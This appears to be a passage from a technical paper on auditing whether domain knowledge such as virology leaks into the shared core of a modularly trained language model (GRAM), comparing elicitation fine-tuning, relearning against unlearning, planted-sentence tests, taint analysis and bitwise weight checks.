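Elicitation means prompting or fine-tuning a model to test whether it can recover an ability that seems to be missing. In the GRAM experiments on real data, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from the withheld subject, about 0.5 million tokens. That is 1.3% of the data on that subject in the 800-million-parameter model's training set. They allowed up to 200 passes through the sequences and kept the best result on new text. They describe this as a limited adversary, and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

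The tests on children's stories used only 128 sequences per topic. The table gives compute ratios for the withheld topics.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Frozen core with adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning improved even the filtered models, which had never seen the topics, because it teaches new abilities as well as revealing existing ones. The right baseline is therefore a filtered model given the same fine-tuning. GRAM improved by the same amount as the filtered models, while the model that had unlearned the topics recovered almost completely. GRAM's result rules out shallow removal, in which most of the ability is still there.

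Shilov and colleagues used much more data for relearning. On Wikipedia, an unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an ordinary model, while their own model and a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science each needed 92 million. But when they compared their model with filtered models of the same general ability, it at first relearned biology faster than the one trained without biology articles. They suggest that their method removed some of the knowledge more superficially.

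None of these results puts an upper bound on how many bits leaked. The tests measure average prediction loss, which barely changes if the core has memorized one 64-bit key from B's data. Fine-tuning on other virology papers wouldn't lead the model to output the key, so it could get a perfect elicitation score even if all 64 bits had leaked. The outcome also depends on the auditor's data, learning rate and training time. Faster recovery than in a matched filtered model is evidence of a leak, but equal recovery doesn't rule one out. Elicitation is still a sensible test for an operator who mainly fears that users will regain a broad ability, as long as the fine-tuning budget matches what those users could have.

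Planted sentences give a more direct measure of leakage. The auditor writes 1,000 pairs of invented sentences and, for each pair, tosses a coin to decide which sentence goes into B's training data. After training, the auditor guesses that the planted sentence is the one to which A, with B off, assigns a higher probability. If the training claim holds, about 500 guesses will be right, and chance alone produces 540 or more less than 1% of the time. The sentences should look like the real data. When Ghosal and colleagues tried to remove memorized text from ordinary models, random strings were easier to remove than natural stories, so a test with random strings could miss leaks of ordinary text. As with elicitation, a result near 500 doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

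An upper bound has to come from the training procedure. An auditor can apply taint analysis to the training program by labeling each domain's data and giving each weight the labels of everything that went into its updates. Each of Tiwari and colleagues' experts then carries only its own domain's label. In GRAM, the core gets the virology label from the first virology batch that updates it. Even with p_as at 0, the core gets the label the first time it is trained on ordinary text while a trained virology module is running.

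The auditor should also check the real program, which may contain errors the analysis missed. Instead of doing two full training runs, the developer can train a small version twice for a few hundred steps, with the same seed and settings but different data for B, and compare A's weights bit for bit. As in tests of a running model, the developer first has to do two identical runs and confirm that the results match. Mixed-up gradients or a shared limit on update size would probably change A's weights within the first few steps.
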